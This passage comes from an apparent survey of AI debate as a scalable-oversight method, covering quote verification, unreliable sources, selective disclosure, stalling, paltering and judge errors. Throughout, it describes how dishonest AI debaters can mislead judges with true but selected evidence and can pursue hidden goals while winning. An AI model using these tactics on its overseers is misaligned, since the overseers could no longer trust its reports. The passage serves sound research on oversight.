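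### What happens without the quotes

Khan and colleagues ran two further versions of the experiment with the model judge. When the debaters could argue but not quote, accuracy fell, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. When the debaters could quote but not argue, accuracy rose well above that of the normal version. The same thing happened in consultancy. The arguments made this judge less accurate because any free text gave the side with the wrong answer a chance to explain the evidence away. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because they make a debate easier for people to follow.

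They didn't repeat this test with human judges, but people seem to have depended on the quotes too. Of the 16 judges who answered a survey, 13 said they mostly relied on quotes to decide.

This result is awkward for the theory of debate, in which the truth comes out through objections and replies. Several other findings point the same way:

- Khan and colleagues got their best accuracy with model judges after only one or two rounds.
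- Kenton, Siegel and colleagues cut their debates from three rounds to one and saw no significant change.
- In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates, although the longer ones gave them more to read.
- Radhakrishnan's debaters never saw each other's arguments, yet they still helped the judge.

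In Radhakrishnan's experiment, a judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67 per cent of the time, presumably because the wording of some questions reveals the answer. A judge that also read the two opening statements scored 73.1 per cent, and 77.7 per cent after training on the answer key. No rule limited how much debaters could quote, so they could have defeated the purpose of the experiment by quoting the whole story, but the amount they quoted stayed about the same throughout training.

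The self-play study also helps separate the value of hearing both sides from the value of letting them reply to each other. Besides ordinary consultancy, it includes double consultancy, in which the judge hears a consultant for each answer.

| Questions | One consultant | Double consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.5% | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| Hard | 56.7% | 62.0% | 65.7% |

Debate beat a single consultant by 9 points on both easy and hard questions. Adding a second consultant alone accounted for nearly all of that gain on the easy questions and about 5 points on the hard ones, so the debaters' replies may have contributed there. A second consultant didn't help in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's experiment on code, perhaps because the judge could already see the whole program, leaving no hidden evidence to present.

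Debaters still need arguments as well as quotations. QuALITY questions are about what a text says, and a well-chosen passage often comes close to answering them. Even so, Khan and colleagues found that the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes in 26 per cent of the debates that human judges got wrong. The most common problem was that the debater with the right answer had quoted the wrong passages, which happened in 67 per cent of those debates. Better debaters could avoid that mistake, but they still couldn't find a decisive quotation in a story that didn't contain one.

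The labels also help only if the judge follows them. Khan and colleagues found that model judges sometimes accepted unverified quotes despite their instructions. The software could easily fix this by deleting unverified quotes before the judge reads the argument.

### Access to the text or better judgement?

A judge who can't see a story is bound to learn something from debaters who can. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested whether debate also improves a judge's reasoning by comparing tasks where only the debaters could see a text with tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, such as mathematics, logic and science questions. They used nine tasks, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debaters and four models of varying strength as judges.

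When the judges could not see the article, three of the four did better with debate than with consultancy or unaided guessing. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did no better after a debate than without one. All four did best when they could read the article.

When no text was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy but was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. GPT-3.5 gained slightly from debate (p = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse after judging a debate between copies of itself than when it answered alone. Khan and colleagues had found much the same when they tested debate without a hidden text.

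So most of the improvement over an unaided judge in the story experiments probably came from access to the text. That doesn't explain the advantage over consultancy, because consultants had access to the text too. Part of that advantage arises because consultancy is a weak baseline when the model is assigned an answer to defend. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also let the model choose its answer. On the hidden-text tasks it chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, and judges were then more accurate with a consultant than with a debate. However, judges were much better at noticing when the model had chosen wrongly if they saw a debate.

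An appendix to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* questions whether a quote tool is realistic, because the people who oversee a very capable AI system will often have the same documents it has but lack its knowledge or reasoning ability. Khan and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a strong model may know things from its training that it can't trace to any document, which leaves it nothing to quote.

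But some real cases resemble the hidden story. Nobody can read all the research on a medical question, or every email in a large lawsuit, so a judge in either case depends on others to find the relevant page. Michael and colleagues' judges reached 84 per cent accuracy after seeing less than 4 per cent of the text. That text was a short story, so the result may not hold for a collection the size of a library, though it would be encouraging if it did.

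### When the document itself may be wrong

Fiction makes the quote tool look stronger than it would be elsewhere, because a story can't be wrong about its own plot. Once software has confirmed that a sentence is in the story, the debaters can argue about what it means, but not about whether the author got the facts right.

In the holiday debate, the software verifies Bob's quotation from the passport office's website about the two-week service. If the service closed last month and nobody has updated the page, the quotation is still genuine and V(s, D) is still 1. This is a proper external check, but it establishes only attribution, meaning that a given source said a given thing. It does not show that the source is right.

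The trouble gets worse when the debaters can choose their sources. Suppose fifteen web pages discuss a claim, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong about it. A page picked at random is nine times as likely to support a true claim as a false one. But a debater arguing for the claim will look for a page that supports it and quote that one. If the claim is false, there is still a 79 per cent chance that at least one of the fifteen pages supports it (1 − 0.9¹⁵). If the claim is true, at least one almost certainly does. The debater is therefore only about 1.26 times as likely to find a supporting page for a true claim as for a false one.

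An opponent can partly fix this by citing the pages that disagree, usually thirteen or fourteen of them. That works if the pages' errors are independent. If ten of the pages copied the same mistaken press release, the count will favour the wrong side, and quotations from all ten will pass the check.

### Linked evidence about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate with open sources. They recruited 68 people in the United States to judge 121 claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness. The answer key came from a dataset whose makers had checked each claim against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant.

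For each claim, the researchers searched the web and gave GPT-4o a pool of sources to cite. They deliberately included both accurate sources supporting the true version of the claim and misinformation supporting the false one. Accurate sources were plentiful, but they often had to search unreliable sites to find the misinformation. They also had GPT-4o expand the search engine's short extracts, so the debaters were partly citing GPT-4o's account of a page.

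The check on this evidence was much weaker than a string match. The debaters themselves marked what they considered evidence and attached a link. Some of the AI judges were instructed to count evidence as verified if it came with a link. The human judges could question the debaters but couldn't open the sources.

Debate still improved the human judges' accuracy, which rose from 63.2 per cent before the debates to 70.1 per cent afterwards. With a consultant, it fell from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. The ten-point difference in final accuracy was statistically significant (p < 0.01), although most of it came from judges who already held mainstream views about the pandemic. GPT-4o as a judge scored 69.8 per cent after a debate, almost the same as the human judges.

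Much of debate's advantage over consultancy came from judges who started with the right answer. Among those who were confident in it, 26.7 per cent abandoned it after a consultancy, but only 13.1 per cent did so after a debate.

Selection and practice may explain part of the difference. The 51 people who judged the debates had all judged consultancies first, and the researchers had chosen them for thoughtful engagement and clear reasoning. Before the debates, they were about as accurate as the full group had been before the consultancies, so they did not know more about COVID-19, but they may have been better at weighing arguments.

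The researchers supplied sources for both sides of every claim, so judges could not favor a side just because it had a citation. They had to consider what the sources said, who had published them and how the debaters used them. A gain of 7 points is respectable under those conditions. Human judges in Khan and colleagues' story debates had a much larger gain, beating people who had no help by 28 points, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison.

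### Citations that misled the judge

Two transcripts show that a link to a source guarantees little. In one consultancy, the consultant had to argue against the true claim that the virus that causes COVID-19 belongs to the same species as the virus behind the SARS outbreak of 2002–2003. The consultant cited the international committee that classifies viruses, saying it had placed the two viruses on separate branches within a group called "Severe acute respiratory syndrome-related coronavirus".

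That group is the species. The consultant had cited a reliable source that supports the opposite conclusion, and even included the fact that proves it. The judge asked twice for specific evidence from the committee, got the same citation again, and ruled the claim false. A string match wouldn't have helped, because the group's name is genuine. An opponent could have won by pointing out what the name refers to.

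In the other transcript, two debaters argued about whether men often have higher levels of antibodies than women after exposure to the virus. According to the answer key, they don't. The debater defending the claim cited a British study in which 43 per cent of male donors had plasma rich enough in antibodies for a trial, compared with 29 per cent of female donors. The opponent accepted that men may produce more antibodies at first, but cited research showing that their levels fall faster.

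The judge had leaned towards "false" and switched to "true", which the experimenters counted as an error. The switch was understandable, because both debaters' evidence could be accurate. They disagreed about whether the claim referred to levels soon after infection or over a longer period, and the judge could not have settled that by opening every link.

Both links the first debater gave for the figures led to secondary reports of the studies. To confirm the 43 per cent figure, a reader would have had to check the debater's wording against the report, and then the report against the study. A quote tool covers only the first check.

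### Disputing a source

The simplest way to deal with unreliable sources is to let the debaters argue about them. Rahman and colleagues did this in their 2025 design. They told debaters to analyse the opponent's evidence critically and promised credit for exposing flaws in its reasoning. They told AI judges to evaluate the credibility of the sources and ask how strong and relevant each citation was. Human judges could ask similar questions between rounds.

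In the antibody debate, the judge asked whether the studies cited by the second debater had any limitations. In its next speech, that debater cited one of the studies again, added another source and mentioned no limitations. The first debater could have pointed some out, but spent its last speech on the meaning of the claim. Nobody discussed how any of the studies had been carried out.

This may be typical. Rahman and colleagues had two AI models label the debaters' methods of persuasion. Both models detected the use of conflicting evidence in 67 per cent of cases, but they agreed that a debater had attacked inconsistencies or fallacies in only 7 or 8 per cent. Debaters apparently prefer to answer an inconvenient source with another source. The judge then has two conflicting citations and no independent way to choose between them.

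Debaters can sometimes narrow a dispute about a source's reliability to another external check. If Alice thinks the passport office's page is out of date, she can point to the date on the page, or to a newer notice on the same site saying that the service has closed. She can do this without persuading the judge that government websites are unreliable in general. Software can confirm that the notice exists and is newer. Similar checks could show that a journal has retracted an article, that a news report gives a different figure from the study it describes, or that five websites have published the same text word for word.

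*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* introduces a witness rule for benchmark questions that would also suit disputes over sources. A debater who challenges a source would have to attach something checkable, such as a retraction notice or a newer version of the page. This would stop debaters from dismissing every inconvenient source as biased. It would also prevent them from successfully challenging some bad sources, since a study can be badly designed without anyone having published a correction.

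When no such record exists, Alice has to cite a second source against the first, and Bob can challenge that one too. The designers can end this by agreeing on a list of trusted sources before the debate starts. Khan and colleagues make a similar suggestion, that useful debates will quote trusted sources or data. A fixed list also stops a debater from searching the whole web for the one page that happens to be wrong.

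The drawback is that any error in the list becomes a systematic error. If the passport office's site is on the list and its page is out of date, Bob can quote it in every debate about passports and win every time. Alice will learn to quote it too, just as she learned to give in to the judge who was sure that passports always come within days. The verdict now depends on the page instead of the judge's opinion, but it is still wrong, so the traveller misses the flight.

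## Misleading a judge with true evidence

A debater whose sources are all accurate can still mislead the judge by choosing what to quote. Suppose every page on the agreed list is right and up to date. Bob can argue for Bali by quoting the temperature chart, the hotel prices and the passport office, and leave out the page about the rainy season. Software will verify all three quotations, and a judge who opened the three pages would find nothing wrong with them, because the problem is what Bob left out.

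### Feature debate

Kovařík and Carey isolate this problem in a simplified game called feature debate. They describe the world as an endless list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The question is about a quantity f that depends on some of these features. For example, f might be 1 if a building is safe and 0 if it isn't. The game has four steps:

1. Both debaters see every feature, and each gives an answer between 0 and 1.
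2. They take turns revealing features until each has revealed N.
3. The judge estimates f from the 2N revealed features.
4. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's estimate wins.

Alice answers a, Bob answers b, and the judge estimates m. Alice's payoff is |m − b| − |m − a|, and Bob's is the negative of hers. The judge can check one feature per debate. This discourages lying, as the single pixel does in the cat-or-dog game, so Kovařík and Carey assume that every revealed value is true. The debaters can only choose which features to reveal.

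The judge in this model is almost ideal. This judge starts with the right probabilities for every feature and updates them correctly, so that

m = E[f | the revealed values]

which is the average of f over all the worlds that fit what the debaters have revealed. The one flaw is that the judge treats the features as if nobody had picked them. Shown two bad reviews of a restaurant, this judge would treat them like two reviews drawn at random, although the debater went looking for bad ones. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a paper in economics, uses the term "naive belief" for a similar mistake, the belief of someone who assumes that the other side has disclosed every result it obtained.

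If f depends on at most N features, feature debate finds the truth even with this judge. Either debater alone can reveal all the relevant features, and the judge then knows f exactly, whatever the other debater reveals. Neither debater can therefore gain by giving a wrong answer.

A single extra feature can remove this guarantee. Suppose a claim is true only if N + 1 conditions all hold, and they do. The honest debater can reveal only N of them, while the opponent spends every turn on irrelevant features. The judge's estimate then depends on how likely the judge initially thought the last condition was. If it seemed almost impossible, the estimate stays close to 0 even though the right answer is 1. Kovařík and Carey's proof uses a condition with a prior probability of zero, which makes the error 1, the largest possible.

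In a less extreme example, a building is safe only if it passed ten inspections, and the judge thinks it was as likely to pass each one as to fail. The building in fact passed them all. Alice, who argues that it is safe, can reveal only five of the results, and Bob reveals five facts about the paint. Five results are still unknown to the judge, who therefore estimates the probability that the building is safe as (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3 per cent. Even if Alice had revealed nine results, the estimate would have risen only to 50 per cent. If the building had failed an inspection, Bob could have reduced the estimate to 0 with one reveal, so the rules favour whoever argues that something is wrong.

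The effect on the debaters' answers is worse than the effect on the judge. Both debaters can predict that the judge will end at 1/32, so each does best by answering 1/32. After training, a system that had seen all ten passes would report a 3 per cent chance that the building is safe.

### Many weak points against a few strong ones

Many questions have evidence on both sides. Kovařík and Carey use log-odds to model the case where each piece of evidence is independent of the others. If p is the probability that a claim is true, its log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), so 50 per cent corresponds to 0. Each piece of evidence adds a fixed weight to the log-odds or subtracts one from them. Adding a weight of 1 means the evidence is about 2.7 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and adding a weight of 2 means it is about 7.4 times as likely.

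Suppose the judge starts at 50 per cent. The evidence for a claim has weights of 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the evidence against it has weights of 2 and 2. All the evidence together gives 7 − 4 = 3, or a probability of about 95 per cent. But if each debater can reveal only two pieces of evidence, each will choose its strongest, and the judge will see 2 and 1 in favour and 2 and 2 against. The total is then −1, or about 27 per cent, so the judge thinks the claim is probably false.

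| Reveals per side | Weight for | Weight against | Judge's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 27% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| 5 | 6 | 4 | 88% |
| 6 | 7 | 4 | 95% |

The second reveal makes the judge less accurate, so a slightly longer debate is not always better. From the third reveal onwards, the debater arguing against the claim has only irrelevant facts left. Short debates favour a side with a few striking points over a side with many modest ones, so a claim that rests on dozens of small studies could easily lose to two good objections.

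The judge's error equals the difference between the weight of evidence each side has left to reveal. After two reveals each, the supporter still has evidence worth 4 and the opponent has none, so the judge's log-odds are 4 too low. The judge can't see this error but can sometimes work out how large it might be. Suppose the judge knows that only eight features matter and that debaters show their strongest evidence first. Four features remain hidden, and none can have a weight above 2, so the true log-odds could be up to 8 away from the estimate. The judge could then work out that the probability lies anywhere between about 0.01 and 99.9 per cent, and so that the debate has settled very little.

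### What the judge can learn from silence

The judge in the building example ignored the obvious clue that Bob never cited a failed inspection. Bob wanted to show that the building was unsafe, so he would have cited one if it existed. A judge who allowed for this would conclude from Bob's talk about paint that the building had passed all ten inspections.

Economists have studied this kind of reasoning since the early 1980s. *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) starts from the classic result that people have to reveal everything when others assume the worst about whatever they withhold. If buyers assume the worst about any car without an inspection report, the owner of the best car will show a report. The owner of the second-best car then has a reason to do the same, and so on, until only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain by showing one. The argument works only if every owner can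 prove how good their car is.

Debaters can help the judge draw this inference by making general claims. If Alice says that all ten inspections were passes, Bob must either name a failure or let the claim stand, as with the undisputed pixels in the cat-or-dog game. Kovařík and Carey left general claims out of their model to keep it simple, but they consider such claims one of the most promising additions. Their result about N + 1 features therefore shows a risk in debates that consist only of separate facts.

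A judge can infer much less from a debater's silence when the rules impose it. In the example with weighted evidence, both debaters used their two reveals, so the judge could not tell that one had four more pieces of evidence and the other had none.

Heckett and Conitzer (2025) found a way to measure this difference in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*. In their example, a politician wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage usually came with higher or lower productivity. Two biased economists know all the cases. One has 32 examples that support their side, and the other has 8. The politician has time to check only four from each. Both economists can supply four true examples, so the examples alone don't show which side has more support.

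The politician can, however, announce an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries with seven-letter names. Name length has nothing to do with wages, but an economist with 32 examples is more likely to have some that fit. In the full version, the politician randomly marks about 0.45 per cent of all possible sets of four examples, and a marked set beats an unmarked one. If both economists submit marked sets, the politician looks up the winner in a table filled in at random beforehand.

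The economist with 32 examples can form 35,960 sets of four, of which about 162 will be marked. The other can form only 70, and usually none will be marked. Even when the second economist has a marked set, the first has so many that at least one of them will almost certainly win. Heckett and Conitzer prove that the politician can identify the better-supported side at least 99.99 per cent of the time.

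That figure assumes that each economist knows which examples the other has. If they don't, the politician can rank all the possible sets of examples at random and choose whoever submits the higher-ranked set. The wrong economist then wins about 0.2 per cent of the time, or 70 times in 36,030. The same rule would help in the example with six pieces of evidence against two. If each debater reveals two pieces, one has 15 possible pairs and the other has one, so the better-supported side wins 15 times in 16.

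However, the rule counts evidence without weighing it, so it would favour six weak studies over two decisive ones, and a debater could gain an advantage by splitting one study into ten. It suits questions like the one about the politician, where every example counts equally and the answer depends on which side has more.

### Stalling and the last word

A dishonest debater can also use true facts to waste an honest opponent's turns. Suppose Alice recommends Alaska and has three good reasons to show the judge. Bob truthfully reveals that the airline has cancelled Tuesday's flight to Anchorage. The judge's confidence in Alaska falls sharply, so Alice has to use a turn to reveal that the traveller is booked on Wednesday's flight. Bob then reveals that the hotel has closed a wing, and Alice has to reveal that the traveller's room is in another one. If Bob can do this three times, Alice runs out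 of turns before she has given any of her reasons.

Kovařík and Carey build this into their model by giving a question an unlikely problem and an equally unlikely solution. At first, the judge's estimate hardly changes, because the problem probably doesn't exist. When one debater reveals the problem, the estimate drops to 0, and it recovers only when the other debater reveals the solution. Adding more problems, or requiring several reveals to explain one problem away, makes the stalling more effective.

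Other questions cannot be answered until every fact is known. Suppose ten switches control a light, and flipping any one of them turns it on or off. A judge who knows the positions of nine switches still has no idea whether the light is on. If neither debater can reveal all ten, they both do best to answer 50 per cent, which is 50 percentage points from the truth whether the light is on or off. If the judge instead expects nearly all the switches to be down, each switch revealed to be up reverses the judge's confident belief about the light, so the debater who speaks last wins.

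Developers can easily measure any advantage from speaking last by running the same debate in both orders. Kovařík and Carey suggest that if the order changes the rewards a lot, the debate is probably far from finding the truth. But a debate can pass this test and still fail, as in the examples with the inspections and the weighted evidence, where the judge reaches the same wrong estimate whoever speaks first.

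### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate with true but selected evidence in their 2018 paper. They used MNIST, a standard collection of images of white handwritten digits on a black background. Both debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to a total of four or six, and could not lie about the pixels. The judge saw only the revealed pixels.

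The researchers trained the judge, a small neural network, to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Like the judge in feature debate, it had not been trained on pixels chosen to mislead it. The researchers deliberately kept it fixed, because training it on the debates would have required giving it the right answers, and debate is meant for questions where nobody can supply them.

The debaters were not trained either. A search program chose each pixel by trying 10,000 continuations of the game and running the judge on the results. It therefore played almost perfectly against this particular judge, which trained debaters might not manage.

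The game had two versions. In the first, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. In the second, the liar had to commit to a wrong digit before the first pixel was revealed, and the judge compared only the two digits the debaters had named. To give the liar the best chance, the program tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win if any succeeded.

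| Pixels | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar free to switch | Honest wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

When the judge saw six pixels and the liar had to commit to a wrong digit, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent. This comparison slightly favours debate, because the judge chose among ten digits without debate but between only two with it. With ten options in both cases, the gain was 15 percentage points. Even so, a judge that didn't account for how the pixels were chosen did better with pixels picked by two opponents than with random ones.

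Commitment helps because it stops the liar from changing answers during the debate. Without it, a liar can begin with pixels that suggest a 3 and switch to an 8 when the honest debater rules out the 3. Commitment also nearly removed the advantage of playing second. With four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 51.0 per cent of games when playing first and 68.4 per cent when playing second. With commitment, the figures were 83.8 and 86.7 per cent. Under Kovařík and Carey's test, which came a year later, such a small difference is a good sign.

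In most of the lies that still succeeded, the dishonest debater persuaded the judge that the digit was an 8 or a 9, such as by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. Most of the strokes in a 5 are also in an 8, so the honest debater could show nothing that an 8 would lack. Revealing one black pixel where an 8 would have been white could have exposed the lie, but the rules didn't allow it.

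Quote tools have the same gap. They can confirm that a sentence is in a document, but a debater can't use a quote to show that the document lacks a warning it should contain. Letting debaters request a verified search of the whole document would partly close this gap, since the search could return "no matches".

### True statements about false conspiracies

People can also end up believing something false after hearing mostly true statements. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed the theory with an AI model that argued either for or against it, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classified 91 per cent of the theories as false.

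In one experiment, the researchers allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence. In another, with 818 different people, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Instructions to GPT-4o | Change in belief, arguing for the theory | Change in belief, arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Accurate arguments only | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

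The instruction to be accurate weakened the case for the theories far more than the case against them, which is encouraging for debates where both sides can use only verified evidence. But the case for the theories still had an effect. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15 per cent of conversations in which GPT-4o did not argue for the theory at all, often because it began to set out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When GPT-4o did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent as large as when it was free to lie.

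The remaining false claims don't seem to explain this, because belief still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations. Costello and colleagues attribute the effect to paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. The model could emphasise suggestive facts, leave out context, or put two true claims side by side so that they seemed connected. The researchers did not preregister this experiment and used an older model, so the exact figures matter less than whether paltering worked at all, which it did.

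These participants heard no opposing debater, but everyone who had heard the case for a theory received a correction afterwards. They read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a second copy of GPT-4o that rebutted the first one's false claims. In the two experiments where GPT-4o models had been free to lie, the correction lowered belief to 3 to 6 points below its starting level.

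That is encouraging, but the correction was an easier task than winning a debate. The first model couldn't reply, the second had read the first one's instructions, and the participants had just learned that the first might have deceived them. The second model also had specific false claims to rebut. A debater whose opponent has said only true things has to explain what the opponent left out, which may be harder to convey.

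### AI agents that fill in the gaps

AI judges make similar mistakes. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sets of social media posts about six real events. Each post was consistent with the original records, but the researchers had selected and arranged each set to suggest one of 1,090 rumours without stating it as fact. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65 per cent of the time.

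In one case, the posts reported that a police officer was at the scene when an attack began and later that he had died. The model concluded that he was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths. In another, a count of 13 people appeared among reports of a siege, and the model took it as the number of hostages. In both cases, the model added a connection that the posts didn't state and then treated it as evidence.

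Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, and the rates may include some rumours that a model already believed. Extra reviewers hardly helped, which is a more lasting problem. When five copies of a model voted, they accepted 60 to 75 per cent of the rumours, depending on the type of model. A separate AI judge that read the posts and all five reports accepted 58 to 70 per cent. All of them relied on the same selected posts, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

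As in the conspiracy study, there was no opposing debater. Neither the voters nor the judge had a reason to look for weak points, and none of them could consult the posts that the researchers had left out. In the case of the police officer, an opponent could have narrowed the dispute without new evidence by asking which post said that he died first. The judge could have settled that question by reading a few lines.

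Hu and colleagues automated a version of this objection. Their program looked for posts that would establish a claim on their own. Readers of posts about late flights and a crowded terminal may infer that the airport has closed, but only something like an official notice would establish it. When the posts strongly suggested a claim but the program found no direct support, it warned the model, which could then answer "uncertain". The accuracy of four models' decisions rose by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points.

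Some of that gain may come from the new "uncertain" option, which counted as a correct response to a rumour. The program also found direct support for only 39 per cent of the true claims that the researchers had presented in the same suggestive way. Many true conclusions depend on combining several facts, and this check casts as much doubt on them as on false ones. In a debate, the side making the claim could answer the objection by showing how the facts together support it.

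### What an opponent can put right

The main remedy for a misleading selection of evidence is an opponent who supplies the missing context. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) studies advisers with opposing interests. In the best case it describes, both advisers are well informed and the penalty for misreporting is high enough to deter it, so the person they advise can rely on them and always make the right choice. Verified evidence gives debaters little chance to misreport, so debate should come close to this case when both debaters know the relevant facts and have enough room to present them. The story experiments fit this explanation, since judges did better with two debaters than with a consultant who quoted more.

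But *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) cites some models in which competition brings out more information and others in which it brings out less. An important factor is what each opponent knows. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) points out that most earlier work gave all sides identical information, and studies people who each hold different evidence and may have to pay to present it. Two copies of one AI model with access to the same documents would fit the assumption of identical information well. But if only Bob has read the page about the rainy season, Alice can't quote it against him.

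The opponent also needs enough turns, as the stalling example shows, and the judge has to give the missing fact its proper weight. Liu and colleagues tested whether presentation could sway people when both sides used the same facts. They had AI models write debates about detective stories, with one side accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Neither side could invent facts or bring in outside evidence. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches in one of four ways: repeating an early impression, using fallacious reasoning, adding jargon, or making the speeches longer.

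Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. The rewriting shifted their choices towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2). The individual techniques shifted choices by 7 to 11 points, but the groups were too small to show that any single technique worked by itself.

Liu and colleagues kept only debates in which rewriting one side's speeches had changed the mind of at least one AI judge. They left the other side's speeches unchanged, so nobody pointed out the fallacies or explained the jargon. A live opponent might therefore reduce the effect, and two equally skilled debaters could use the same techniques and partly cancel each other out. The experiment still shows that an opponent who sticks to the facts and ignores the manipulation is not enough to protect the judge.

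### What a correct verdict leaves open

Opponents have a reason to correct a misleading impression only if it affects who wins. Holland and colleagues examine what a debater can do when the impression doesn't affect the outcome. They separate the debater's task of winning from any other goal it might have in what it tells the judge. A debater with several winning arguments can choose the one that also serves another goal.

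Suppose the unsafe bridge in their example has a design fault, carries too much traffic and has missed three inspections. Alice can prove that it is unsafe by citing only the missed inspections. The verdict is correct and everything she said is true, but the judge may blame the maintenance crew for the whole problem. Bob won't mention the design fault, because more evidence that the bridge is unsafe would help Alice win. An experiment that scored the verdict against an answer key would record a success.

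Holland and colleagues also show that a correct answer can reveal something nobody asked about. Suppose a warehouse has two rooms of equal size, and three-quarters of the faulty parts are in one of them. A program has to find one faulty part, so it picks parts at random until it finds one. Its answer is always correct, but the part comes from the worse room three times out of four, so the answer is also a clue to which room is worse. If the program controls how often it searches each room, it can make the clue stronger or weaker while still giving only correct answers.

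Their remedy for debates about random processes lets Bob challenge a consistent lean in Alice's stated probabilities. It works well against that tactic, and Alice wins less than 1 per cent of the time when her lean is large enough to detect. But it would not stop her from choosing to talk about the missed inspections.

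## What still depends on the judge when the final check is external

A debate's verdict can be wrong even when external checks answer every leaf question correctly, because someone still has to decide how to divide the question and what the answers together imply.

The notation separates the oracle O, which takes a leaf question and returns an answer, from the procedure M, which divides the original question, sends the leaf questions to O and combines the answers. If both debaters play perfectly, the outcome should be M(O). Buhl and colleagues describe M as the full version of a debate, with every possible argument and counter-argument and a judge at the end of every line. Running M is impractical, so a real debate follows one line and relies on strong players to reach the result M would have reached.

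Trusting a debate therefore requires two claims. The first is that well-played debate produces M(O), which theorists can prove for particular protocols. The second is that M(O) is true, which no theorem about debate can establish because it depends on how well M and O fit the world.

Replacing a person's answers with a sensor or a look-up changes O, but people still choose M. In *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (May 2025), Geoffrey Irving, a co-author of the original debate proposal, lists some of the choices in M: whether to let debaters make counter-arguments, when to consult a person, and how to train the judges.

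### One question, answered in two ways

One narrow factual question in the holiday debate is whether a passport the traveller applies for on 1 June will arrive before the flight to Bali on 17 June. Bob says it will and divides his claim into three parts: the passport office offers a two-week service, the traveller qualifies for it, and two weeks from 1 June is before 17 June. In one version of the debate a person answers every question, while in the other software answers the three leaf questions.

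| Point in the debate | A person answers everything | Software answers the leaf questions |
|---|---|---|
| Does "in time" mean before take-off, or with a day to spare? | Opinion | Opinion |
| Does the passport office's website count as evidence? | Opinion | Opinion |
| Do Bob's three parts cover the whole question? | Opinion | Opinion |
| Does the office offer a two-week service? | Opinion | Look-up on the website |
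| Does the traveller qualify? | Opinion | Comparison of the application with the listed conditions |
| Is two weeks from 1 June before 17 June? | Opinion | Calendar |
| If all three parts are true, will the passport arrive? | Opinion | Opinion |
| Has Alice had enough chance to object? | Opinion | Opinion |

The second version is much better protected against a judge with odd ideas about passports, but Bob can still win it with a false claim. Suppose the office's two weeks cover only processing, and delivery takes another four days, so the passport arrives on 19 June. All three of Bob's parts pass their checks, because "two weeks" means processing time in the first part and the whole wait in the third, so M(O) is wrong even though O has made no mistake.

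Buhl and colleagues identify this as a weakness of M. A debater may define a term differently in different sub-claims. Judges who see only the leaf questions may not notice, and software that sees only those questions won't. Cross-examination would help, because Alice could ask a copy of Bob what "two weeks" includes. Prover-estimator debate, the protocol Buhl and colleagues had in mind, has no such step, but they hope later protocols will combine it with cross-examination.

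Designers can make some of these decisions for the judge by writing M in advance. For example, they might require any claim about a delivery date to include postage. They then apply their opinion once, before anyone knows which side it will favour, and other people can inspect it. But any mistake in the rule becomes a systematic error, as with an agreed list of sources.

It's hard to write rules that leave the judge nothing to decide, even in mathematics. In the competition mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the instructions let Alice use well-known facts from an undergraduate degree without proof. If she used a more advanced result without proving it, the judge had to mark her solution incorrect. The judge had to decide which results were advanced, so Alice could give the right final number and still lose because the judge didn't know a standard theorem she used.

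The judge has much less to do when fixed rules of arithmetic or logic determine M, as in counting primes or checking a formal proof in Lean. Passport questions have no such rules, and neither do most questions about medicine, business or history, where people have to decide which facts matter and how much.

### Why 99 per cent accuracy is not enough

O's average accuracy can be misleading because debaters choose which questions it has to answer. Suppose M could raise 10,000 leaf questions and the judge would get 100 of them wrong. A judge who faced these questions at random would be right 99 per cent of the time.

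Now suppose Alice has written out a correct transcript of 10,000 steps, one for each question, and a dishonest Bob chooses which step the judge checks. He chooses one of the 100 that the judge gets wrong, so Alice loses, and she loses again if they repeat the debate. A judge who is 99 per cent accurate on average is therefore wrong in every one of these debates.

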